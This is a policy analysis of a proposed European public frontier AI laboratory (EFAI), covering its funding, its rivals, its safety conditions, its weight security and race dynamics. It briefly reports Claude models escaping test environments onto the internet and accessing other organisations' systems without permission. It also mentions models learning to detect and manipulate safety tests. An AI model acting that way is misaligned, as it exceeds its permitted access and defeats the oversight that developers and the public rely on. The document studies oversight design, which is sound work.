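Supporters of this strategy think copying offers even less. Jano Costard runs innovation contests at SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation. In the agency's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026), he argues that a laboratory that copies what the leaders did five years ago will end up five years behind. That is true, but in December 2026 Kimi's makers were only about three months behind the developers of the best closed models. A follower can get close to the frontier by copying recent work if it has enough money and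 chips. EFAI has too little of both, which is the better argument for trying something else.

Past advances give some reason to think that small laboratories can do important work. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. They trained their largest version on eight GPUs in three and a half days, or about 670 GPU hours. Researchers at Stanford developed FlashAttention, and a group at universities in Munich and Heidelberg led the work behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. EFAI would have far more computing power than any of these teams used for its first experiments.

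The Centre for Future Generations adds that a non-profit can take risks that commercial laboratories avoid. A company under pressure to release its next model has less reason to spend years on an approach that may fail.

Leicht accepts that new methods deserve some funding but calls them "long shots". Leicht's main objection is that a developer with more computing power and talent will probably find any much better method first, because it can test more ideas and test them at the scale where some of them start to work. The transformer fits this argument, since its inventors worked at one of the richest AI companies. *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026) reports that one of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, now wants to build a European AI and puts the cost at €50 billion, partly for data centres that are available quickly. That is up to 50 times EFAI's starting budget.

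Finding the method first might not be enough either. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. CERN had benefited from Brookhaven's openness in the same way. If EFAI published a method that made training 50 times as efficient, Anthropic and OpenAI could apply it to far more chips within months. Everyone would then have better AI, but EFAI's members would be no closer to independence.

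EFAI might keep an advantage if the method depended on skills that were hard to copy, or on data that only European companies and hospitals held. It could also delay publication, as many university laboratories do while they apply for patents. The founders would have to decide how far such delays were compatible with open science.

Private investors have already funded companies in two of the four fields on the February list. AMI Labs, founded by the French AI researcher Yann LeCun, works on world models. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, works on reinforcement learning. Johannes Otterbach of SPRIND cites both as proof that European AI companies can raise a billion dollars in one round. EFAI's partner AMD is betting $8.2 billion on the virtual worlds of a researcher known as the "godmother of AI", according to Euronews' *Nvidia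 rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026).

These investments weaken the founders' claim that such research is too long-term for private money. EFAI would add more in fields that investors neglect. Methods that make a model's reasoning easier to inspect, or its behaviour easier to guarantee, are good candidates because much of their benefit goes to the public, and a company cannot charge for it. They would also suit open science better, since a safety method still serves its purpose when other developers use it.

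As a research programme, EFAI looks like a reasonable use of €1 billion. Leicht would include bets of this kind in a broad portfolio and objects mainly to treating them as a route to independence. The evidence so far supports that objection.

### A contest and a virtual institute

SPRIND is pursuing new methods through Next Frontier AI, a contest with a €125 million budget. An international jury chose ten teams from applicants in more than 30 countries. Each team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as how much data or energy a system needs. One team is building models that learn from the parameters of other neural networks instead of from text or images.

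The contest has three stages over 24 months. Each of the ten teams receives up to €3 million, up to six then receive another €8 million each, and up to three finalists receive a further €15.5 million each, for a maximum of €26.5 million per team. SPRIND takes no shares in return, and at the end it will help the three winners look for up to €1 billion each from public and private investors.

SPRIND can drop a weak idea after a few months, which is much harder for a laboratory with permanent staff. The teams also started in July 2026, well before EFAI could hire anyone. But a winning team that spent all its money on computing would get only about 5 to 18 million H100 hours over the two years, compared with the 200 million that governments plan to give EFAI over the same period. It would make sense for small teams to find promising methods and for EFAI to test the best ones at scale.

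RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, connects researchers who stay at their own institutions. The Commission launched the pilot in November 2025 to develop AI and use it in other sciences, for example to improve cancer treatments (European Commission, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’*, 2025). Of its €107 million, €75 million is for research networks and doctoral training, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. A year later, ELAI, a consortium with institutions from 17 countries, won the competition to pilot the institute (Nauka w Polsce, *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie*, 2026). IDEAS, Sankowski's institute, is the only Polish partner.

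| | EFAI | Next Frontier AI | RAISE pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | More than €1 billion to start | €125 million | €107 million |
| Main funders | Companies and governments | German government | EU research budget |
| Who does the research | One laboratory | Ten competing teams | Existing universities and institutes |
| Countries | 7 | 5, including Britain and Switzerland | 17 |
| Time frame | Five years from 2027 | Until autumn 2028 | A pilot, with expansion planned in the next EU budget |

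When the Commission presented its plans for AI in science, Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations complained that they tried to do too much at once. In the centre's press release *The RAISE trilemma*, he gave the EU three options: help academics get computing time, fund ambitious projects as SPRIND does, or build a frontier laboratory with its own staff. European governments have since started something close to each. Their total funding is modest by the standards of frontier AI, so splitting it among three organisations is a disadvantage. But RAISE and the contest together cost less than a quarter of EFAI's starting budget, and closing both would not make EFAI a rival to Anthropic.

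### What the experts advised

The European Commission's AI Office asked more than 100 experts, including developers, investors, academics and government representatives, how the EU could strengthen its position in frontier AI. *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises their advice, which puts private companies first. The experts wanted the EU to remove barriers to private investment, and called computing infrastructure and its energy supply the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also asked for more capital for growing companies, clearer rules on training data and better ways to attract and keep talent.

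Only some of the forum's participants also recommended public funding for risky projects, and they wanted it to cover both today's methods and alternatives. EFAI partly fits this minority recommendation. The funding for today's methods comes from EUROPA, whose prize is worth at most tens of millions of euros. The forum included companies and investors who would benefit from the main recommendation, but its point about computing power is consistent with nearly every cost estimate.

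The experts considered models behind the frontier an imperfect substitute for the best ones, so they also advised the EU to secure access to foreign models. The EU could use its large market, its regulatory power and its strengths in other parts of the AI industry as leverage, and work with countries in a similar position. EFAI would contribute little to these negotiations for several years.

They thought the next one or two years could be decisive. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Nobody can reliably predict when such a race will end, but a laboratory that opens in the second quarter of 2027 would spend much of that period recruiting.

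### EFAI and the three tests

EFAI does not meet the capability test, and under its founders' chosen strategy it could do so only by making an unusually large discovery. Even then, a company rather than EFAI might build the resulting model. EFAI plans to turn its research into start-ups, which could then be sold, so its members could pay for a breakthrough without gaining secure access to it. AMD bought Silo AI, a leading Finnish AI company, for about $665 million in 2024, and Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring any start-up that receives computing time to guarantee that members keep access to its models after a sale.

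EFAI has better funding than earlier European AI projects. Five years is long enough to train several models and learn from mistakes, which Apertus's team could not do. A fixed number of GPU hours will also provide more computation as governments install newer chips, but the leading companies get newer chips too, and buy more of them every year. The governments' contribution is still only planned, and the private partners' €800 million would sustain a medium-sized research institute but not a frontier developer.

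EFAI cannot yet pass the safety test because the legal body that would run it does not exist. Reliability was one of the project's aims in 2025, but an aim does not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous training run or delay a release. The founding governments could create that power in the EDIC's statutes, which they must agree on before the Commission can approve the consortium. EU law requires member states to hold most of the votes in an EDIC, so private partners could not outvote them on safety. Adding such rules will probably be harder once the consortium exists, because its members, staff and industrial partners will already have plans that depend on the original statutes.

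## Which safety conditions could a public developer hold that companies do not?

Safety conditions in EFAI's statutes would make a difference only if they went beyond what the leading companies already promise and what the law requires.

### The existing promises and laws

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally promised to pause training and release if its protections could not keep up with its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

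Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include security against most state hackers and internal controls that bind even the chief executive, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A public developer could start from these recommendations when setting its own safety conditions.

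Anthropic mostly checks its own compliance. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an outside party reviews each year whether it followed its main procedures. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic can itself change the policy that sets these rules, and it issued five versions between February and July.

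Anthropic has recently gone further than the policy. It has reportedly given outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (its parameters) and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A public developer would have to improve on this conduct as well as on the written promises.

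On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set minimum internal standards by 31 January. They have set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

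The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, which in most cases includes hiring outside evaluators. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, must still obey the Act.

| | Binding? | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
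|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No | Mostly Anthropic | Damage to its reputation |
| White House accord | No | Each company's auditor and directors | None specified |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for the largest developers | The state's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

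The AI Act does not cover systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes, or models that a laboratory develops and uses solely for scientific research. A non-profit that kept its models for its own research could therefore have fewer legal duties than Anthropic, unless its founders wrote equivalent duties into its statutes.

### Testing and the power to stop a run

Neither the accord nor Anthropic's policy gives an outsider the power to stop a training run. Belfield describes how governments could introduce such a power. At first, a developer would have to submit a detailed argument that a planned run was safe enough. Later, it would need a regulator's approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and researchers for some high-risk biology experiments.

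A charter could also require tests during the run. Training a model with 10^26 operations on 40,000 H100s takes about ten weeks, and the laboratory saves copies of the model as it trains. It could give testers one copy a third of the way through and another at two-thirds, and wait for their approval each time before continuing. Two three-day tests would lengthen the run by six days, though the chips could run other experiments in the meantime. Testers would also need to examine the model during the second stage of training, which has produced many of the recent gains in capability.

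The funders should choose and pay the testers, because an auditor who depends on the laboratory for work has a reason to be lenient. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a good candidate while Britain remains outside EFAI. A laboratory could still weaken the testing by giving testers too little time or only a version of the model with all its safeguards on, so the statutes should guarantee minimum access. Even good testers can miss things, and Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

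Someone also has to be able to act on a bad result. In the Centre for Future Generations' plan, the political representatives on the governing board would have to approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one auditing the laboratory's mission and the other its safety framework. The members would also agree in advance on the capability levels that trigger stricter security or oversight.

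This is a better design than a company's board supervising itself, but neither expert board could stop a run on its own. The political board would receive quarterly reports, so a ten-week run could start and finish between two of them. One solution would be to let the experts suspend a run for two weeks, after which it could resume unless the political board extended the suspension. The experts could then act quickly, and governments would still be responsible for any long delay.

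Governments could enforce the suspension through the public computing centres where the laboratory trains, by releasing GPU hours in instalments, each after a successful test. Anthropic's outside evaluators have no such control over its computing. The laboratory could get around the condition by renting chips elsewhere, so the charter would have to cover all its computing, including anything private partners donate. Auditors could look for undeclared runs by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips, a method Belfield describes. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be running another job.

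### Internal use and incidents

A model can cause harm before its release, especially if researchers use it to build the next one. Anthropic already reviews models before internal use and monitors how staff and AI agents use them, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Amodei has also announced that the company will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

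This question has become more urgent. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models.

A public developer could require outside approval before its staff used a new model for AI research. An auditor would receive logs of all internal use, and the limits would apply to the director too. This condition would most likely fail through exceptions, since every deadline can look like an emergency. Each exception should therefore expire after a few days and be reported to the board.

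Incident reporting has a clearer baseline in the EU code, which gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A public developer's charter could also require it to report near misses inside the laboratory. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Early reports of such cases would help other developers check their own test environments.

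An outside safety institute should receive these reports along with the Commission, because the Commission both sponsors EFAI and enforces the AI Act. A similar conflict weakened the supervision of Galileo. The laboratory should also publish a summary of the reports. Governments could still hide an embarrassing incident by classifying it, so staff need a protected way to report it themselves.

Anthropic already has a policy against retaliation towards staff who report violations (Anthropic, 2026). A public laboratory could offer weaker protection, because treaty organisations usually have immunity from national courts. CERN's staff, for example, take employment disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. The founders would therefore have to write whistleblower protection into the laboratory's rules.

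### Computing power for safety research

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* estimates that AI companies spend about 2% of their research budgets on safety, compared with 50–90% in other industries. That comparison is doubtful because a drug trial, for example, tests both whether a medicine works and whether it is safe. According to Anthropic's data for one week in July 2026, about 6% of its research compute went to safety.

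If that week was typical, Anthropic uses the equivalent of about 120 to 420 million H100 hours a year on safety. EFAI expects 100 million GPU hours for all its work, and a fifth of that would keep about 2,300 chips running all year. Even a generous share of a small laboratory's computing would therefore add little to the world's total, but it could support work that companies neglect and protect that work when a deadline approaches.

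A promise to reserve computing power for safety research is easy to break. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. People familiar with the team later told journalists that it never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. A public computing centre could make such a promise harder to break by keeping a separate account of the computing hours reserved for safety research and offering unused hours to outside researchers. The laboratory might still relabel ordinary work as safety research, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Outside experts could decide which projects qualify, as they already do for scientific applications to EuroHPC.

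LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, does the kind of research these hours could support. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, which would buy only 5 to 18 million H100 hours even if it spent nothing on staff. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an AI agent's next action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

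The risk of harm is hard to estimate when the evidence fits more than one explanation. Suppose one explanation has a 90% probability and implies a 1% chance of harm, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 60% chance. The average risk is 6.9%, but a very cautious guardrail would use the 60% figure because the second explanation might be true. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proved limits on the risk under this kind of caution and tested them in a simple simulated game. The real world has far more possible explanations than a game, and a guardrail that always uses the highest estimate would block a lot of useful work.

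Britain's Safeguarded AI programme aims for stronger guarantees in narrower settings. ARIA, a research agency modelled on ARPA, gave it a budget of £59 million. Engineers would write a mathematical model of an electricity grid, for example, and specify what must never happen. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that this meets the specification. A simpler program would check the proof. A mistake in the model could still cause a blackout, and nobody knows how to write such a model for everything a general-purpose assistant might do.

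Safeguarded AI is also a useful example of how to award a grant. Its original plan set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the AI, and applicants had to explain how they would govern and secure it. EFAI's funders could likewise make computing time conditional on a safety plan.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the laboratory's safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection against this in five levels. Level three should stop most criminal gangs and insiders, level four most operations by capable states, and level five those states' highest-priority operations. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level three. Anthropic now recommends roughly level four for the industry's most capable models, but does not promise to reach it alone. According to Williams and Freund, the person who led the work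 on Anthropic's new policy thinks level five is currently impossible.

A public laboratory could make the fourth level a condition of its funding. It would keep the weights on a few machines in one guarded building and require two people to approve any copy. It could also limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up one terabyte. A thief would need about three months to send it out over a connection of one megabit per second. That connection could still carry about 20,000 words per second, which is enough for a research laboratory but not for a service with millions of users.

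Spreading the computers across several countries would make this protection much harder. The 400-gigabit link in the earlier multi-site training example could carry the same model in 20 seconds. Gigafactories pose a similar problem because a private company would run each site and rent chips to other customers, so the laboratory would need its own locked section with separate staff. Members' security agencies could test the laboratory's security by trying to break in, and the computing centre could withhold computing time until the laboratory fixed any weakness they found. Small exceptions for researchers' convenience would probably do more damage than an open decision to lower the standard.

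A laboratory with staff from many countries cannot protect its weights by excluding foreigners, as the American order of June 2026 tried to do with Anthropic's models. European governments vet their own citizens for access to EU secrets and generally accept one another's clearances, but not everyone with a clearance needs access to the weights, so the laboratory should limit access to staff whose jobs require it. The Centre for Future Generations proposes admitting only trusted members to sensitive projects and letting the members expel a country that passes on technology without permission.

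Expelling a member would come too late if its intelligence service had already copied the model. Copying the weights would be harder if it required approval from employees of two different nationalities.

### What to publish

A safety laboratory can publish much of its work openly, including ways of inspecting a model's reasoning, failed experiments and most test results, without helping anyone build a weapon. It should withhold instructions for getting around safeguards until developers have had time to fix the weaknesses, and withhold detailed tests of weapons knowledge for longer.

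Training methods are harder to classify, because publishing a more efficient one would also help developers with weaker safety conditions.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes three stages for releasing models. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once open release became too dangerous, it would license weights only to approved companies. It would sell access to the most dangerous models, which it would run only on its own computers.

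The first stage should probably end at the threshold where Anthropic's policy requires filters and access controls, which is when a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The filters run on the company's servers, so anyone with the weights could run the model without them. A public laboratory that published the weights of such a model could not meet even this existing standard. It could instead let outside researchers run experiments on its own machines, though they would have less freedom than with a copy of the weights.

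The main argument against withholding weights is that an equally capable model may already be available. When Chinese open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, a European laboratory slightly further back might add little danger by publishing its own. But the laboratory cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it should base the decision on tests of how much danger the new model adds. Outside experts should set the criteria before training begins.

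### Can governments keep their own conditions?

The Centre for Future Generations expects public funding to protect a laboratory from the commercial pressure to "release or perish". But governments have their own reasons to hurry. A defence ministry may want a model before testing is complete, and an economy ministry may want domestic companies to have it before their competitors do.

Earlier joint projects show that a ban on military work can last, but governments can also reinterpret it. CERN's convention forbids work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to make its results generally available. The ban has been easy to keep because particle accelerators have few military uses. ESA's convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", but in November 2025 its members funded a satellite programme intended partly for security and defence users. A frontier AI model would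 be much more useful to an army than a particle accelerator, so a ban on military work would probably be harder to keep than CERN's has been.

The founders could make conditions easier to tighten than to loosen, for example by letting a simple majority add a test but requiring every member's consent to remove one. Suppose that in a crisis each of seven governments has an independent 70% chance of wanting to drop a condition. A majority would want to drop it 87% of the time, but all seven would agree only 8% of the time (0.7^7). A real crisis would probably push most governments in the same direction, so requiring unanimity would protect the condition less than this calculation suggests.

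Unanimity would also make it hard to remove a test that had become useless. The statutes could therefore protect the requirement that outsiders test each model, but let experts update the tests. Requiring unanimity only to weaken safety conditions would not slow the laboratory's ordinary work.

A funding contract could also require computing centres to stop providing computing time if the laboratory broke a condition. The outside testers would report the breach to all members and publish it, so that no single government could suppress the finding. Governments could still vote to change the contract or secretly fund the work elsewhere, but this would be harder to do unnoticed if the laboratory had to announce every change to its conditions a month before it took effect.

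## Would those conditions leave it behind the commercial labs?

Researchers use "safety tax" to mean the capability a developer loses through safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "alignment tax". For a public developer, it would mean releasing models later, having less computing power left to make them more capable, and giving up some promising lines of research.

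### The cost of waiting

A month of testing before release puts the released model a month further behind. The delay does not build up, because researchers can start on the next model while testers examine the last one.

Limits on internal use can slow the research itself. Suppose a new model would make the laboratory's researchers 20% faster, but they have to wait 14 days before using it, a delay Anthropic plans to try. The work they do in those 14 days would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days.

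The conditions would leave a public developer behind only if they delayed it longer than other developers delay themselves. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so a public developer that did the same would lose no ground to it.

### The cost of moving computing power to safety

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose two developers have equal computing power and their effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. One of them moves a share s of its capability compute to safety research. It reaches its rival's present level after L years, when growth has made up for the missing share:

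(1 − s) × g^L = 1, so L = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

If the developer gives up 30% and g is 6, the lag is about 0.2 years, or ten weeks. The table shows the lag in months for other values, and all of these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Share given up | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 13.2 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

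A value of 6 includes only the estimated improvement in algorithms, while 24 also includes fourfold annual growth in computing power. The 70% row is close to an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), where a company taking part in a general slowdown cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%.

Faster progress shortens the lag but does not reduce the sacrifice. A rival that keeps the 30% has 1.43 times as much effective compute whatever the value of g, and each month of lag represents more capability when g is high.

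These lags are comparatively short. EFAI's small computing budget would already put it 20 months or more behind the commercial labs, and a 30% safety share would add about ten weeks.

### Why the formula may understate the loss

The formula assumes that both developers improve their methods equally fast. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of progress as proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With the same staff and 30% less compute, a laboratory would progress about 15% more slowly and lose almost two months every year, on top of the original ten weeks. If AI agents did nearly all the research, less compute would also mean less labour, so progress would be 30% slower and the laboratory would lose 3.6 months a year. It could recover some of this by learning from other developers.

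Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their research AI now does. Tadepalli reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic's research compute also grew. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Limits on internal AI use would hold back a public developer if AI caused the acceleration, and a small budget would hold it back if compute did.

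A short lag could also mean a large difference in capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a leading lab takes 18 months to get through this period at full speed. Halving its capability research extends this only to 22.1 months, because the supply of chips keeps growing and the slower lab reaches the later stages with more of them.

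In the same equations, a 30% cut delays a lab by about two months. But progress accelerates so much that the leader makes half of its gains in the last three months, so the slower lab would be only about 61% of the way there when the leader finishes.

### The cost of closing off research

A charter could also rule out whole methods. Bertuzzi reported that the plans for EFAI included agentic AI and reinforcement learning, and a developer committed to Bengio's goal-free "Scientist AI" might have to restrict both. Reinforcement learning is behind many recent gains, and a laboratory that abandoned it without a good substitute might never build a competitive agent, so no formula can give the resulting lag.

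Other safety methods would put the developer at little disadvantage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes improving a model's behaviour by adding synthetic text to its ordinary training data, with only a marginal effect on general capability. A charter that required tests and results would therefore hold the developer back less than one that banned techniques, unless a technique turned out to be dangerous in itself.

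### Could safety be an advantage?

Abecassis and colleagues call reliable AI an "unmet market need", but they cite no sales figures or customer surveys. The claim is plausible because small errors add up in long tasks. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that makes a mistake in 3% of steps. A bank might well prefer the first model even if the second could solve harder problems.

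Little of the sales evidence bears on demand for safety. Deutsche Telekom sold all the capacity of its Munich data centre, which suggests either that German companies will pay for locally controlled computing power or that computing power is scarce. Abecassis and colleagues mention that American start-ups increasingly use Chinese open models. Some buyers will evidently accept a model slightly behind the best, but low prices and the freedom to modify it are likelier reasons than safety. Domyn, whose selling point is European control, still earns little.

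Anthropic shows that a company founded on safety can earn substantial revenue. Its annualised revenue rose from nothing to roughly $10 billion within three years, according to *Two Anthropics*, a post on a personal blog. But its models were also among the most capable, so the revenue does not show whether customers were paying for safety or capability.

Customers also have little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits other people. A hospital wants a model that reads scans correctly, and the leading companies already compete to provide one. The hospital gains almost nothing if the same model also refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Public money is most useful for safety work that protects people other than the customer, but that work is also the least likely to bring in revenue.

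Abecassis and colleagues point out that a public partnership would not have to pursue short-term profit or market share. It could skip minor releases and spend the time on one good model. Their plan covers only the computers for training and lets members decide how to serve users.

Having few users frees computing power for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the accounts of one frontier lab, which used at most 27% of its compute budget to serve paying customers. A public laboratory with the same compute budget and no customers could therefore devote up to 27% to safety and still match that lab's other work.

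A public laboratory would not have as much computing power in total as the commercial labs, whose customers pay for their chips. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers paid it more than it spent on compute and infrastructure. A company can also free up computing power for extra safety work by serving fewer customers, without delaying its next model. A public laboratory without customers has to take that computing power from its research.

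### Would it add another competitor?

A new developer could make the existing ones less careful. In Gan's model of competing labs, each lab gains from finishing early because it is more likely to win the market, but it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. It accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated hazard by more than

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chances, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With three labs, this threshold is 8.3% a month. A fourth lab raises it to 10.6%, because each lab has one more rival to beat and bears a smaller part of the danger.

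| Competing labs | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations. The direction of the effect matters more than the numbers, but even the direction depends on the assumptions. The world has at least four serious developers, counting the Chinese ones, and in the model four labs race as fast as it allows, so a fifth changes nothing unless it brings dangers of its own.

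The model also treats all labs as equals, but a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A newcomer two years behind three equal leaders would therefore have about a 5% chance of winning, and the leaders would have little reason to speed up because of it. A European developer would put more pressure on the other labs as it became more successful.

### Can one careful developer change the others?

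The newcomer's own caution would not slow anyone else, because its entry would add a competitor to the race. If one of Gan's three leading labs cut its capability research almost to zero, the other two would cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. This would achieve 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule binding all three would bring. But the other two would be responding to the loss of a strong competitor already in the race.

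The developer might also abandon its conditions once it fell behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but each one raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind, and especially after their opponent had chosen it.

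This is weak evidence of how a laboratory would behave. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed, and they found the effect of falling behind in a later, exploratory analysis, where it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. The players also had no charter, and rules enforced by outsiders are meant to stop a trailing developer from doing what these players did.

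A general slowdown would help more. In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier". The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reports that von der Leyen planned to invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support such efforts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that measuring text prediction ignores the second stage of training.

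If the leaders agreed to halve their pace, a developer 12 months behind would catch up in two years by continuing at full speed, which would give the leaders a good reason to abandon the agreement. A public developer would therefore have to accept the same limits, at least once it came close, and so might never close the gap.

A public laboratory could improve the odds of a slowdown by advancing safety research, even without leading the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses labs that choose between racing and slowing down together. In its analysis, faster progress in safety makes joint restraint easier to sustain, although racing can remain a stable outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. When the danger is low, racing continues and permanent joint restraint is impossible.

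The developer would probably have little direct influence on other companies. *Two Anthropics* says Anthropic's founders believed that a safety-minded lab had to stay at the frontier, where competition over safety would pull its rivals into a "race to the top", but it doubts that this has worked. A forum post by Charbel-Raphael points to a more concrete mechanism, a commitment in Anthropic's policy to match a competitor's precautions for highly capable models. A lab with much weaker models would be unlikely to trigger that commitment.

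Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". This is more convincing for influence over laws than over companies. If a public developer showed that outside testing added only six days to a ten-week training run, companies would find it harder to tell regulators that a testing requirement was unworkable.

### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

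Some opponents of a new laboratory would put the effort into a treaty and an inspection agency instead, because they see the lack of enforcement as the bigger problem. A project that merged the leading companies and paused development might reduce the danger, but they consider it unrealistic.

Their plan is to agree on red lines before building the agency. Governments followed a similar order to protect the ozone layer, signing a general convention before the Montreal Protocol set detailed controls. The idea has political support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

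Belfield describes how such an agency could grow out of the existing national AI safety institutes. They would test models together, agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. Only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could be easier to enforce than nuclear controls. At least six manufacturers make each of the goods on the nuclear control lists, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

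Inspectors would have trouble deciding what to look for. Belfield's proposal concentrates on very large training runs, and 10^26 operations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that. An agency would so have to watch how companies use all their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job and its purpose. They estimate that with additional auditing measures the error could be about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

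The Centre for Future Generations also makes the main argument for a laboratory. Making frontier AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem, and the Centre does not think Europe can leave it to foreign companies or to regulation. Regulation is not enough because inspectors can stop a dangerous model but not design a safe one. The argument does not show that the research needs a new frontier developer, since scientists could do some of it inside existing companies or on open-weight models.

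### One project or one more

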